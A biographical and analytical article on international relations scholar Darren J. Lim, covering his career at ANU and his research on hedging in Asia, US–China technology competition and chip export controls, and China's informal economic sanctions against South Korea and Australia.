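# Darren J. Lim: career and research in international relations

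## Education, university posts and first research

Darren J. Lim is a senior lecturer in international relations at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He studies how governments use trade, investment and technology for political ends, especially in the rivalry between the United States and China. That rivalry shapes much of governments' policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because they decide who may buy advanced chips, or which foreign technology to keep out, partly in response to each other. Lim studies the rivalry rather than AI systems themselves. He co-wrote several of his later papers, with Andrew Kennedy on competition in technology, G. John Ikenberry on the international order that China might lead, and Victor Ferguson on Chinese economic pressure. He also hosts *Australia in the World*, a podcast on Australian foreign policy.

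A few terms recur throughout this work. Economic statecraft is a government's use of economic rewards or punishments to reach foreign policy goals. Economic coercion is the punishing form, in which a state threatens or imposes economic harm to make another state change its policy. Economic security means policy to protect a country from such pressure, supply failures and the loss of key technology. Geoeconomics is the study of how economic tools and ties serve national security and geopolitical aims.

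If a country sells most of its beef to one large neighbour, the neighbour can practise economic statecraft by cutting its beef tariff to thank the country for diplomatic support. Threatening to stop buying until the country cancels a military exercise is also economic statecraft, in the form of coercion. The exporting country's government pursues economic security when it helps its farmers find other buyers before any threat arrives. A scholar who asks which government has the stronger bargaining position is working in geoeconomics.

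Lim has described his research differently over the years. When he was a lecturer, Policy Forum's page *Darren Lim* listed his main subject as economic statecraft, "diplomacy and coercion". The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, now lists economic security first, which it says includes coercion, competition in technology and industrial policy (state support for chosen industries).

### Law, economics and Princeton

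Lim holds first-class honours degrees in law and economics from Monash University in Melbourne, according to his ANU profile. He then practised corporate law at King & Wood Mallesons and worked as an associate, a legal assistant much like a US law clerk, to the Chief Justice of the Federal Court of Australia. He also did research in Brussels for the International Crisis Group, an organisation that studies armed conflicts and ways to prevent them. He held all three jobs before his postgraduate study, according to *Dr Darren Lim*, a speaker page of the Australian Institute of Company Directors. His profiles list the jobs in different orders and give no dates for them.

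At Princeton, Lim earned a master's degree in public affairs and then a doctorate. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr Darren Lim*, he completed the doctorate in 2014 at the Woodrow Wilson School of Public and International Affairs, since renamed the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs. The school is a policy school, separate from the university's Department of Politics.

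The same profiles omit the title of his dissertation, but an author's note from April 2014 describes its subject. The note accompanies *Globalisation and war* (2014), a commentary Lim wrote while still a student for The Strategist, on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site. According to the note, his research question was how countries in Asia resolve conflicts between their economic and security interests, and he was looking at the microeconomic foundations of interdependence, that is, at the firms and workers who gain or lose from a trade relationship.

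The commentary addresses an old dispute about whether trade prevents war. Those who think it does point out that fighting cuts trade, which hurts firms and consumers, and they expect political leaders to care. Sceptics accept the economic cost but doubt that it restrains anyone once territory or national pride is at stake, since the public then tends to rally behind its government. Lim argued that the general question has no useful answer until it is split into two: how badly war would disrupt a particular economy, and how much influence the people who would lose money have over their government.

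His example was the dispute between China and Japan over islands in the East China Sea. He took his answers from the writer Richard Katz, who thought economic ties strongly discouraged conflict because China needed Japanese investment for jobs and tax revenue, Japan needed the Chinese market, and both governments owed their legitimacy to economic growth. Lim called the case persuasive but put more weight on Katz's questions than on his answers. He advised countries like Australia to identify the companies, unions and consumers inside a possible belligerent with the most to lose from war, and to help them gain influence over policy. He also noted that trade had failed to prevent war in Europe a century earlier. The commentary is too short to show what his dissertation concluded, but it does show his interest in which groups inside a country bring economic pressure to bear on its decisions.

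### Posts at ANU, and his namesakes

Lim started at ANU as a visitor in the Department of International Relations, part of the university's College of Asia and the Pacific, according to *Darren Lim*, a National Interest author page from just after his doctorate. He joined the staff in June 2015. The Australian Institute of International Affairs profile lists him as a lecturer in a different unit, the School of Politics and International Relations. By April 2019 he was a senior lecturer, one rank below associate professor, according to the introduction to an interview by Meegoda (2019), *Australia's Foreign Policy Objectives and Challenges with Dr. Darren Lim*.

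Sources disagree about where Lim works, probably because ANU has international relations units in two colleges. The School of Politics and International Relations is in the College of Arts and Social Sciences. The Department of International Relations, where he was a visitor, is in the Coral Bell School of Asia Pacific Affairs, part of the College of Asia and the Pacific. Some sources list Lim as a member of the Coral Bell School, and the company directors' page, from 2026, names the College of Asia and the Pacific but no school.

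The university's own records suggest otherwise. In April 2026 ANU's *Academics*, the staff list of the School of Politics and International Relations, had him as a senior lecturer with an office in the School's building. In June *Dr Darren Lim*, a page on the site of ANU's School of Regulation and Global Governance, still gave his college as Arts and Social Sciences. In July the College of Asia and the Pacific published a brochure with what ANU calls a full listing of the college's academic researchers, arranged by the part of the world they study. Lim's name is not under Australia, China or the United States, the headings where he would fit.

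Restructuring at the university does not explain the discrepancy either. ANU (2024) proposed a realignment that kept both colleges and moved the Crawford School of Public Policy out of Asia and the Pacific. A harsher proposal for Arts and Social Sciences in July 2025 would have abolished the Research School of Social Sciences, which includes Lim's School, and removed two lecturing posts in international relations. The university received 1,105 submissions, its finances improved, and it dropped both ideas. ANU's *College of Arts and Social Sciences Implementation Plan* (2026) closes only three vacant posts in Lim's School. ANU's *News* shows that the School was still publishing under its own name in August 2026.

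Lim's post is therefore most likely in the School of Politics and International Relations, and the speaker page is probably mistaken, perhaps because it used an old biography. He could also have moved after mid-2026 or have a secondary affiliation with the other college, but the university's pages record neither.

Citation databases also confuse him with other people called Darren Lim. Rankless' *Darren J. Lim*, a profile built on the open database OpenAlex, combines his papers on China and Australia with a 2019 study of how social media users respond to disinformation, by Edson Tandoc, Rich Ling and a different Darren Lim. It also includes an article on computer animation and shadow puppets. The disinformation study is the only paper the profile marks as a hit, so the profile's totals are useless as a measure of this Lim's influence.

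### Foreign aid and the Security Council

Lim published his first substantial paper while still at Princeton. It challenged a well-known finding about the ten countries that hold temporary, two-year seats on the United Nations Security Council, whose votes richer states may want to buy. Temporary members get more American aid, more World Bank projects and International Monetary Fund loans with fewer conditions, according to a summary of the evidence by Good Authority, a website on which political scientists explain research. Yet Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, two political scientists at New York University, had found that during their terms these countries also become less democratic and their economies grow more slowly, which they blamed on the money.

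They reasoned from selectorate theory, which starts from the assumption that leaders want to stay in office. To do so, a leader must keep the loyalty of a winning coalition, the group whose support he needs. In a democracy that group is large, so the leader does best by providing things that benefit nearly everyone. A dictator can survive by paying off a few people. But he needs money to pay them, and if it has to come from taxes, he must leave his citizens free enough to work productively, which also leaves them freer to organise against him. With money from abroad, he can pay his supporters and suppress everyone else, and the economy suffers. By this reasoning, a Council seat should do the most damage in autocracies.

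In *Misplaced Blame*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Bashir and Lim (2013) tested whether aid explained the bad outcomes in countries that served on the UN Security Council. Omar Bashir was a colleague from Lim's doctoral years in Princeton's politics department. They reasoned that if aid does the harm, the harm should disappear among Council members whose aid did not rise. They therefore restricted the analysis to those countries and compared their Council terms with periods in other countries where aid had changed in a similar way. The bad outcomes remained and were still worst in nondemocracies. A second test with a different design further weakened the case against aid. Individual cases also fitted the pattern. Nigeria won a seat in 1977, and by 1981 its income per head had fallen by 19 percent while the aid it received had also fallen.

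That left the bad outcomes unexplained, and the paper suggests two possible reasons for them. A seat on the Council may make a government less afraid of international sanctions, and so freer to adopt damaging policies. Or the countries that win seats may already differ from those that do not. The second possibility would also cast doubt on other research, because many scholars treat election to the Council as close to a natural experiment, an event that changes a country's position for reasons unrelated to its economy or politics.

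In *Aid*, a reply in the same issue, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) accepted that Council members do badly even when their aid stays flat, and said their theory predicted this. Aid is only one kind of what they call "easy money", and a government that cannot get aid can borrow. Nigeria's foreign debt rose from 4 percent of national income in 1976 to 20 percent in 1981. In Guyana, another country whose aid fell after it won a seat, debt rose from 149 percent to 238 percent in two years. Across countries, Council membership tended to push debt up except where aid rose sharply, as one would expect if loans and aid were substitutes. They also argued that the critics, in measuring aid, had confused a country's chance of getting any aid with the amount it got.

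Bashir and Lim seem to have won the narrow point that extra aid cannot be the whole reason Council members fare badly, though their opponents did not insist that it was. It is harder to say whether the larger theory suffers. The debt figures show that money could have arrived through borrowing, but they do not by themselves show that the borrowing caused the slow growth or the repression. A fair test would also need a comparison with countries that had no easy money, and these become harder to find as more kinds of income are counted as easy money.

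### Hedging in East and South Asia

In his doctoral years, Lim studied how a state behaves when its economic and security interests conflict. He returned to that question in the paper that made him known among scholars of Asian security. In traditional international relations theory, a smaller state facing a rising power can balance, by arming itself or joining others against that power, or bandwagon, by taking the power's side. Most East Asian governments seemed to be doing neither. They traded and talked with China while keeping up their ties with the United States, and scholars began to call this hedging. Scholars eventually applied the term to almost every country in the region.

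In *Reassessing hedging* (*Security Studies*, 2015), Lim and Zack Cooper, an American specialist in Asian security, proposed a narrower definition of hedging. They argued that much of what people called hedging involved no security trade-off. A government can trade with two rival powers, for example, without having to choose between them. But a smaller state that wants both a great power's protection and the autonomy to decide for itself usually has to give up some of one to gain more of the other. Lim and Cooper therefore defined hedging as signalling that makes it unclear how far a smaller state shares security interests with the great powers. A government that hedges in this sense gives up some protection to keep its position ambiguous.

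Under the looser definition of hedging, Japan looks like a hedger because it trades heavily with China and relies on the United States for its defence. But it also has a treaty of alliance with Washington and a territorial dispute with Beijing that Lim had written about in 2014. For Lim and Cooper, either commitment tends to rule out hedging. Past choices like these create what they call path dependencies, which reinforce balancing and make ambiguity hard to signal. Japan's trade with China, however large, does not alter its alignment. Many other Asian states have an American alliance or a serious territorial conflict with China, so Lim and Cooper conclude that hedging is much rarer than most scholars had supposed. ANU's page for the article lists 207 citations in Scopus. The confusion of names does not affect this figure because it covers only one paper.

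The 2015 article is widely cited, but scholars still disagree about what hedging means. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) complained that they use the term in "different and often conflicting ways", which makes it less clear and less useful. Their criticism applies to the whole literature. The 2015 article was meant to settle the term's meaning, but its definition became one of several. Haacke and Ciorciari also observed that most scholars see hedging as a way of dealing with risk, whereas Lim's definition centres on ambiguity. The political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who has written mainly on Malaysia and Singapore, stays closer to the ordinary sense of the word. He defines hedging as a search for insurance under uncertainty, in which a state limits its risks, takes what profit it can and keeps fallback options open.

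A government that spreads its trade and investment among several powers so that none can pressure it could well be hedging by Kuik's standard, but by the 2015 standard it is hedging only if the policy also blurs its security position. The narrower definition is useful because it can exclude countries, and a category that includes every country explains very little. However, it leaves out economic precautions that many governments would regard as the main part of their hedge, and it requires observers to judge how ambiguous a signal is. Lim has nevertheless kept to it. In a 2023 Asia Times article for general readers, he acknowledged that scholars had reached no consensus, then gave essentially the same definition as in 2015.

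His next work on the subject, with the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee, applied the idea to South Asia, where it fitted less easily. *India Is Our Brother, China Is Our Friend* (2017) was about the region's smaller countries, and they wrote it just after Indian and Chinese troops had ended a standoff near the border with Bhutan. In the academic version, *Hedging in South Asia* (2019), Lim and Mukherjee pointed out that theories of hedging rested largely on East and Southeast Asia, where one major power, China, is both an economic opportunity and a security threat, so smaller states have an obvious reason to be careful. South Asian governments caught between India and China had hedged without any such threat.

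These governments should have had little reason to hedge if hedging came from fear of a powerful neighbour. The article reconciles the two regions by returning to the trade-off at the core of the concept and treating a threat as one circumstance in which states hedge rather than a requirement. This makes the idea more general, but it fits the 2015 wording somewhat less well. Ambiguity about shared security interests is easy to picture when a smaller state might need protection from one of the two rivals, but much harder when it fears neither.

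## Research on US–China rivalry in technology and international order

Lim's papers on hedging dealt with smaller states between two great powers. From 2018 he wrote more about the great powers themselves, first with Andrew Kennedy, an associate professor at ANU's Crawford School of Public Policy who studies the politics of science and technology in China, India and the United States. Kennedy's book *The Conflicted Superpower* (2018) examined how America collaborates with China and India on innovation. A later book, described in the Crawford School's *New book explores China's search for technology leadership*, covers the Chinese side.

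### The innovation imperative

Kennedy and Lim's *The innovation imperative* (2018) appeared in the May issue of *International Affairs*. Its title refers to what economists call the middle-income trap. A poor country can grow quickly by moving workers into factories and adopting technology already invented elsewhere. As its wages rise, lower-wage countries take over the simple work while richer ones keep the advanced work, and growth may stall.

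In a 2019 essay for the journal *Global Asia*, which The AsiaN also published as *The US, China and 'Technology War'*, Lim wrote that China had to "produce on the technological frontier" to become a high-income country. He added that the Communist Party's legitimacy rests on a long record of strong growth, so a stall would threaten political stability as well as incomes.

China's finance minister, Lou Jiwei, warned in 2015 that without significant reforms the country had a 50% chance of staying at middle income, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *China's quest for greater technological self-reliance*. The article counts 13 economies that have escaped this middle-income trap, most of which developed more open politics and a stronger rule of law as they did so. China's leaders did not intend to make those political and legal changes, so they had to rely more on innovation to escape the trap.

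For decades China got technology mostly through purchases and joint ventures, with some reverse engineering and outright theft, as the Carnegie Endowment (2017) described. It also spent heavily on its own research. In *Clashes of techno-statecraft*, Moon and Yeon (2024) put Chinese spending on research and development at $40 billion in 2000 and $564 billion in 2020, when the United States spent $664 billion. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan announced in 2015, covered ten strategic technologies and set a goal of making 70 percent of core parts and materials at home by 2025.

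Each route creates different political problems. Buying works only while the leading power is willing to sell. Theft gives that power a grievance. Development at home is slower but safe from an embargo. It also worries foreign governments, because the subsidies behind it can push their firms out of the market.

In his essay, Lim gives two reasons why the dominant power feels threatened. The narrow one is that many civilian technologies are dual-use, meaning they also have military uses. In new fields such as AI and biotechnology, nobody yet knows the full range of uses, so cautious security officials may restrict exports because of a speculative risk. The broad reason is the doctrine, explicit in the Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy, that "economic security is national security". Lim points out that a government could use this doctrine to justify almost any policy it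 thought good for the economy. The dominant power can respond by restricting exports and foreign investment, shutting the rival's companies out of its market, or subsidising its own industries.

The case of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE shows how one side's actions prompt the other's. ZTE had become a large manufacturer but still depended on American semiconductors. In 2018 the Trump administration banned American companies from selling it components because it had violated a legal settlement over sanctions. The ban almost destroyed the company and threatened up to 75,000 jobs. Beijing concluded that it needed secure supplies in the short term and its own technology in the long term. State support for Chinese technology had already alarmed Washington, so this conclusion added to American concerns.

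The ZTE case, though, supports only part of the argument. It clearly shows why an importer of technology feels vulnerable, but it is a poor example of a dominant power striking at a rival's innovation, since the stated offence concerned sanctions. Lim left open whether the case had directly involved national security.

A study of only the United States and China also cannot easily separate the effects of China being a rising power, a middle-income economy and a one-party state. *Technological change and the international system* examines two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, mainly because their leaders feared attack or coercion. This suggests that a government may push innovation even when it has no middle-income trap to escape. Fear and the middle-income trap can both explain China's push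 for innovation, but if fear is the main driver, the push should continue after China becomes rich.

Summers and Kwok (2018), in *Arguments Over Innovation Capacity Miss How Much the US and China Are Intertwined*, objected to the national framing of most such debates. They argued that innovation is globalised, so it is inaccurate to speak of an American or a Chinese capacity to innovate. China's C919 airliner, for example, is a flagship of national manufacturing but uses engines from a Franco-American joint venture. The objection is fair as a description of how companies work, but it is weaker against Kennedy and Lim's argument. Governments can act on a national view of technology even if that view is inaccurate, and their actions then make it more accurate.

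Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *Driven to Self-Reliance*. They cite Kennedy and Lim on China's turn towards developing technology at home, but ask why it came when it did. For about three decades, China had supported its own industries while keeping close ties to foreign innovators. Its need to climb the value chain grew steadily throughout that period, which does not explain a sharp turn. Tan and colleagues propose that the turn came from "knowledge shocks", unexpected events from which a government learns something about its dependence and which let leaders unite agencies with different priorities behind one view. To test this, they analysed roughly half a million articles on science and technology from more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021, and compared the changes with policy documents. Talk of security and self-reliance rose after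 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 and again after the United States began isolating Chinese technology companies in 2018.

Party-controlled newspapers are better evidence of when the official line changed than of why. Even so, Tan and colleagues explain why China chooses to innovate with foreigners or without them, whereas the innovation imperative explains only why it wants to innovate. Lim's account of ZTE already included a shock of this kind, so the two explanations fit together fairly well, with the imperative accounting for the long-term need and the shocks for the turning points.

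### Technology war and decoupling

The 2019 essay appeared while Washington was pressing European governments to keep Huawei, China's largest telecommunications company, out of their 5G mobile networks. Canada had arrested Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou for possible extradition to the United States, and commentators had begun to talk about a race to master AI. Many called all this a technology war, by analogy with President Trump's trade war.

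Lim thought it misleading to compare the US–China technology rivalry to a trade war. Trade wars usually begin when a government protects a struggling industry, and they end when the damage to the rest of the economy makes a compromise attractive. Technology competition may use similar tools, but national security sustains it, and powerful states have always wanted to lead the main industries of their time. He therefore preferred the term "technology competition" and expected the competition to last.

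He also expected the two governments to become more alike. China already had an activist industrial policy, and American leaders had grounds for one too once they treated the economy as a matter of national security. He suggested that the most important effect of the competition might be on the two countries' political systems, with "both sides playing the same game".

At the international level, Lim feared decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment or technology ties between two economies. If the United States and China excluded each other from making sensitive goods, parallel networks of trade and investment would form, and limits on foreign students and joint research could follow. Smaller countries would face demands to choose a side, leaving less room for the ambiguity that Lim calls hedging. Moon and Yeon similarly describe South Korea as facing a "sandwich dilemma" between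 American pressure to decouple and Chinese warnings against it.

Lim wrote that deep interdependence makes both the US and China feel exposed, and that some loosening "at the margins", which he called managed interdependence, could make them feel safer. He also allowed that a restrained competition might produce useful inventions, as the space race had. But he objected to going too far, because businesses and researchers with a stake in the relationship argue for settling disputes peacefully, and decoupling would remove them from the debate. He had made a similar point about China and Japan in 2014. His argument is hard to apply in practice because he gave no rule for telling a marginal restriction from a dangerous one, and every new control can look marginal to the officials who propose it.

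Lim has also researched technology standards, the technical specifications that let one company's equipment work with another's. Moon and Yeon explain that governments compete over standards because companies whose patents are part of a standard gain a commercial advantage, and because standards shape the norms and rules under which a technology spreads. Standards matter for decoupling because two blocs with incompatible standards would find it expensive to reconnect, even if their governments later wanted to.

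### American chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls that have since become the main example of technology competition. A month earlier, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan had called certain technologies "force multipliers" in which the United States must keep the "largest lead possible". Lim explained the controls to a Malaysian audience in April 2024, in a presentation for the think tank ISIS Malaysia. In *Geoeconomics and the strategic equilibrium in the Indo-Pacific*, Lim (2024) set out how the rules covered new lists of items and the activities of American citizens and companies. They also applied to goods made abroad with American technology if the buyer was a Chinese company. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined in restricting lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips.

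During the Cold War, export controls were limited and focused. Lim argued that the 2022 controls differed because Washington thought it impossible to separate the military uses of an advanced chip from the civilian ones. It therefore restricted supply at an earlier stage and accepted the harm to legitimate business. Beijing saw this as an attempt to contain its economy.

Lim classed the chip controls as attrition, which he distinguished from coercion such as China's trade measures against Australia. Attrition is meant to reduce what an adversary can do on a battlefield, whatever the adversary decides. The target of coercion can end it by giving in to a demand, but attrition comes with no such demand, and China has no obvious concession to offer in return for advanced chips. The controls fit well with Lim's 2019 view that technology competition, unlike a trade war, does not end in a bargain.

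He was cautious about whether attrition works. The controls need the cooperation of foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Western firms lose sales and have reasons to look for ways round the rules. It is hard to cover every supplier, and the target has a new motive to find other sources or make the goods itself. Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, had studied the earlier restrictions on Huawei, in which the United States used small, specialised American suppliers of software and equipment to constrain one of the world's largest companies. The method is appealing because a small supplier can have such power, but the target also learns exactly which suppliers it needs to replace.

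Lim saw the central debate as one between "control", or holding China back, and "run faster", or improving America's own performance. He did not say which should win, but he warned that many governments were spending billions on local chip industries of doubtful economic value, so running faster could be wasteful too.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Kennedy has since taken a clearer position. In *The Resilience Requirement* (2024), he wrote that China's progress in 5G, quantum communications and hypersonic weapons gave the United States and its partners a dilemma over how far to keep collaborating. In *America's Advantages* (2025), he called export controls important but hard to rely on, because their effect varies with the technology and the market, some allies are reluctant, and evasion is common. He put more weight on domestic investment, where he found American policy "inadequate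 to self-defeating". Even under President Biden, Congress gave federal research agencies much less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised.

By then few specialists doubted that China could innovate. In the 1990s many had thought authoritarian governments incapable of it, according to Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025). Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* says that China may have missed some Made in China 2025 targets but has "certainly reached the technological frontier". It attributes this to the way the government balanced growth against the regime's survival, cracking down on technology companies from 2020, which destroyed a great deal of wealth, and easing off from 2023. This supports Kennedy and Lim's premise that the party had strong reasons to make innovation work.

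The link from innovation to high income is less certain. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist (not Lim's co-author), told AmCham China that the country ranks tenth in the world for innovation but has an income per head of around $14,500, about a fifth of the American level. Innovation may be necessary for high incomes, but it has not yet made most Chinese people rich, even though China has reached the frontier in several industries.

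Lim expected the competition to last, and it has. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration concentrated on the same sectors, including AI and semiconductors, and both treated technology as a matter of strategic competition, according to *US-China Technology Competition and the Drive to Shape the Future* from Tracking People's Daily. The recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan put still more emphasis on innovation. In the 2019 essay, Lim also hoped that an agreement to end the trade war might offer a way out of the technology dispute, but three years later the United States introduced the chip controls.

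His forecast of convergence looks more accurate now than when he made it. The United States has adopted industrial policy for semiconductors and green technology. China has become a leader in open-source AI models, drones and robotics, and CISAC's *China's New Technology Trap* reports that Beijing is tightening legal restrictions to keep more of its technology at home. Each government has thus adopted a policy it once associated with the other. The resemblance has limits, however. In *The process of paradigm change*, Kennedy (2024) argues that when a country imports an idea about innovation policy, local beliefs about the state's role in the economy shape the result. He calls China's version "guided innovation".

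Chinese developers have made strong AI models despite the chip controls, which fits Lim's warning that restrictions push the target to adapt. This does not settle whether the controls work, because nobody can observe how good the models would be if their developers could have bought any chip, and China was already pursuing self-reliance before 2022.

### China and international order, with John Ikenberry

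Lim's other main collaboration concerns the rules and institutions that a stronger China might want. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, is the best-known defender of the idea that the order the United States built after 1945 can outlast American dominance because it is open and benefits those who join. In a 2014 passage that Tan and colleagues quote, he expected rising states to "embrace the underlying logic of … openness" because it gives them access to trade, investment and technology.

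The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank was a good test of that expectation. China proposed it in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in 2016 with dozens of members, including Britain, Germany and Australia. The United States and Japan did not join. In a 2017 study for the Brookings Institution, Ikenberry and Lim treated the bank as a case of institutional statecraft, the use of international institutions to pursue foreign policy goals. A rising state that dislikes the existing institutions can seek more authority within them, obstruct them, reject them, or create something new outside them, as China did with the bank.

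A new bank gives its founder influence and prestige, but it also limits the founder. China had to accept shared rules to attract other countries, and bending those rules for its own purposes would give them less reason to stay. Ikenberry and Lim therefore saw the bank as a modest challenge to the existing order. However, the bank may not have been part of a strategy at all. Shahar Hameiri and Lee Jones, whose article on the bank appeared in the same issue of *International Affairs* as *The innovation imperative*, are known for arguing that Chinese foreign policy often emerges from competition among ministries, provinces and state companies. If they are right, a single institution is weak evidence of China's overall aims.

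In "China and the Logic of Illiberal Hegemony", published in *Security Studies* in 2023, Lim and Ikenberry used China's domestic system to infer what international order it would build if it became the leading power. They argued that a leading state prefers an order in which its own form of government is safe. Strong liberal rules, open information and outside scrutiny of human rights all threaten the party-state's dominance over China's economy and society. A Chinese-led order would therefore be illiberal, though it could still include a great deal of trade. Weaker states would also find it harder to trust, because a government that accepts few legal limits at home cannot easily convince others that it will accept them abroad.

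This argument is hard to reconcile with the history of Chinese policy. The same party governed China during the three decades when, as Tan and colleagues note, the country took part in open innovation networks. Because the domestic system stayed much the same, it cannot by itself explain why foreign policy changed. Lim and Ikenberry could reply that their theory concerns China as a leader, and that in those decades it was still catching up and had to accept the existing order. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test until China leads something much larger than a development bank.

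### Interference with voters

"Doxing democracy", which Lim wrote with Isabella Hansen in 2018, is about cyber operations that aim to influence a rival country's voters, as opposed to attacks on voting machines or the count. Doxing is the publication of someone's private information without consent. In the best-known example, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and the Clinton campaign and arranged for their release before the 2016 American presidential election. Such material is hard to counter because much of it is genuine, so a government cannot simply correct it, and newspapers have good reasons to report it. Its effect on the result is also very hard to measure, since voters in 2016 heard about the emails alongside everything else in the campaign.

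## Research on economic coercion and Australia's response

Lim has done most of his research on economic coercion with Victor Ferguson, who completed his doctorate in Lim's school at ANU. Ferguson held a research fellowship in Tokyo from 2023 to 2025 and is now an assistant professor in the law school at Hitotsubashi University, according to the university's *Victor Ferguson*. Ferguson's research combines international political economy, global governance and security studies. He and Lim have collaborated since 2018 at the latest, since they cite an interview with a South Korean official from September of that year.

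### Informal sanctions and the THAAD dispute

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD (Terminal High-Altitude Area Defense), an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon and a long-range missile earlier that year. China objected to the system, apparently because it thought the radar could see into Chinese territory and weaken China's nuclear deterrent.

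Over the next 18 months, Korean businesses in China faced repeated difficulties. Inspectors closed 74 of the 112 Lotte Mart supermarkets, citing faulty alarms, sprinklers and fire exits. Travel agencies abruptly stopped selling group tours to South Korea. Customs officers demanded new export documents because the old ones spelled a city "Pusan" instead of "Busan". Beijing denied restricting trade over the missiles, and overall trade kept growing. Korean exports to China rose by about 14 percent in 2017.

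Lim and Ferguson gave a first account of the campaign in *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* (2019). In a fuller study, *Informal economic sanctions* (2021), they asked why China hit some industries and spared others. They define informal sanctions as trade disruption that a government directs for a political purpose without using a sanctions law or admitting what it is doing. In the Korean case, officials selectively enforced ordinary regulations, as they did against Lotte, and gave Chinese companies private instructions, such as the order to travel agencies. State media encouraged consumer boycotts.

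Lim and Ferguson think governments choose this method because they can plausibly deny it. A country that wants to complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) needs clear evidence that the state is responsible. Deniability may also soften the diplomatic reaction and slow the target's response, and if the pressure fails, the government can drop it without admitting defeat. *Just Do It* (2024), a later article on Chinese sanctions, adds a motive. A government that does not acknowledge its sanctions cannot threaten them in advance, so it imposes them and lets other countries draw the lesson. Sanctions over American arms sales to Taiwan are an exception, because China announces them.

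It is hard for a state to deny economic coercion and still use it to warn other countries. When China closed South Korean-owned supermarkets, citing fire safety, the closures could warn South Korea's neighbours only if they recognised the stated reason as a pretext. China has largely managed to do both, perhaps because foreign ministers can recognise coercion without the proof a trade tribunal would require.

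Lim and Ferguson compared industries using more than 250 sources, mostly press reports in English, Korean and Chinese, supplemented by interviews in South Korea. For each industry, they recorded how the disruption happened and what it cost. They then tested three explanations that scholars had developed for declared sanctions.

The best of these concerned exit costs, meaning what each side loses if a trade relationship ends. China disrupted trade in Korean goods and services that its own people could easily replace. Shoppers could go to another supermarket, and tourists could go to Japan or Vietnam. It left alone the semiconductors and other components that Chinese factories needed. Lotte is the most telling example because its businesses fared very differently after the same political offence. Its supermarkets closed, while its chemicals business in China made higher profits than the year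 before. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that the dispute cost South Korea $7.5 billion and China $880 million.

Lim and Victor Ferguson found much less support for the idea that China chose companies with influence over the Korean government. Large family-controlled conglomerates make most of what South Korea exports, so almost any sanction would have hit them. Lotte's trouble began only after it signed a preliminary deal in November 2016 to provide land for the THAAD missile system, and that deal is a simpler explanation than Lotte's political connections.

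A government may also choose targets that please its own industries or public. Electric-car batteries partly fit this explanation. Chinese subsidies covered 40 to 60 percent of the price of an electric car, and during the dispute no car with a Korean battery qualified for them, so carmakers switched to Chinese suppliers. But cars with Korean batteries had already failed to qualify in January and June 2016, before the THAAD announcement. Lim and Ferguson call the battery case the most speculative of their examples.

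### Tourism and the limits of deniability

These explanations do not show why China stopped group tours but let individual tourists travel. Lim and Ferguson attribute the difference to what they call regulatory availability, meaning that a government that wants to deny its sanctions can act only where it already has a suitable rule or licence to use. A fairly small number of state-owned operators booked all group travel, and the authorities could quietly threaten their licences. The authorities had no comparable tool for individual travellers to South Korea, and cancelling flights or inventing an exit visa would have revealed the sanctions. Chinese arrivals fell by 48 percent in 2017, to about four million.

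Lim and Ferguson had examined this system more closely with Rosa Bishop in a 2020 study of Chinese tourism as a tool of pressure. China already had a daily quota for individual travellers to Taiwan, so it could reduce their numbers without creating a new rule. A destination's exposure therefore depends on how China regulates travel to it as well as on how many Chinese tourists it receives.

Their other new idea is opportunism. A government that gives secret instructions cannot easily clarify them or check how people carry them out, so some people will evade them. South Korea's duty-free shops lost their tour groups but reported a 20 percent rise in annual sales, possibly because Chinese traders flew in to buy luxury goods for resale at home. Others will go further than the government intended, as Chinese carmakers may have done when they used the boycott of Hyundai and Kia to press for changes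 in those companies' supply chains.

Regulatory availability is the stronger idea because someone could list a country's usable regulations before a dispute and then check whether its sanctions use them. Opportunism can make a sanction either harsher or weaker, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. Lim and Ferguson drew both ideas from the case that illustrates them, and present them as reasons for more research rather than as tested findings.

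### China's restrictions on Australian trade

Australia was the next large case. Many Australians had assumed that China could not disrupt trade with them without hurting its own industry, which needed their minerals. In the 2021 China Story chapter *Economic Power and Vulnerability in Sino-Australian Relations*, Ferguson and Lim explained that this confidence had weakened by 2020 because education and tourism had become two of Australia's largest exports, and China was the main customer for both.

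In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China's ambassador warned that consumers might boycott Australian goods, and in May beef and barley exporters began to have trouble. Exporters of coal, copper ore, cotton, wine, lobster, timber logs and forage (such as hay) followed. China again gave technical reasons or denied that it had imposed any ban.

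In *Market adjustments to import sanctions* (2023, first published online in 2022), Ferguson, Waldron and Lim asked why the damage was so much smaller than predicted. Scott Waldron, an agricultural economist at the University of Queensland who speaks fluent Chinese, contributed knowledge of the commodities. The three compared the value of each product's exports, both to China and to the world, in the six months after its restriction with the same period a year earlier. They also checked Australian export figures against Chinese import figures and interviewed people in the industries.

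Most exporters found other buyers, which the paper calls reallocation. When China stopped buying Australian copper ore, for example, it bought more from Chile. That left some of Chile's usual customers short, and Australian companies sold to buyers in Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reallocation is easiest when the product is much the same wherever it comes from, other producers cannot quickly increase output, and the country imposing the sanction buys only a modest share of world imports.

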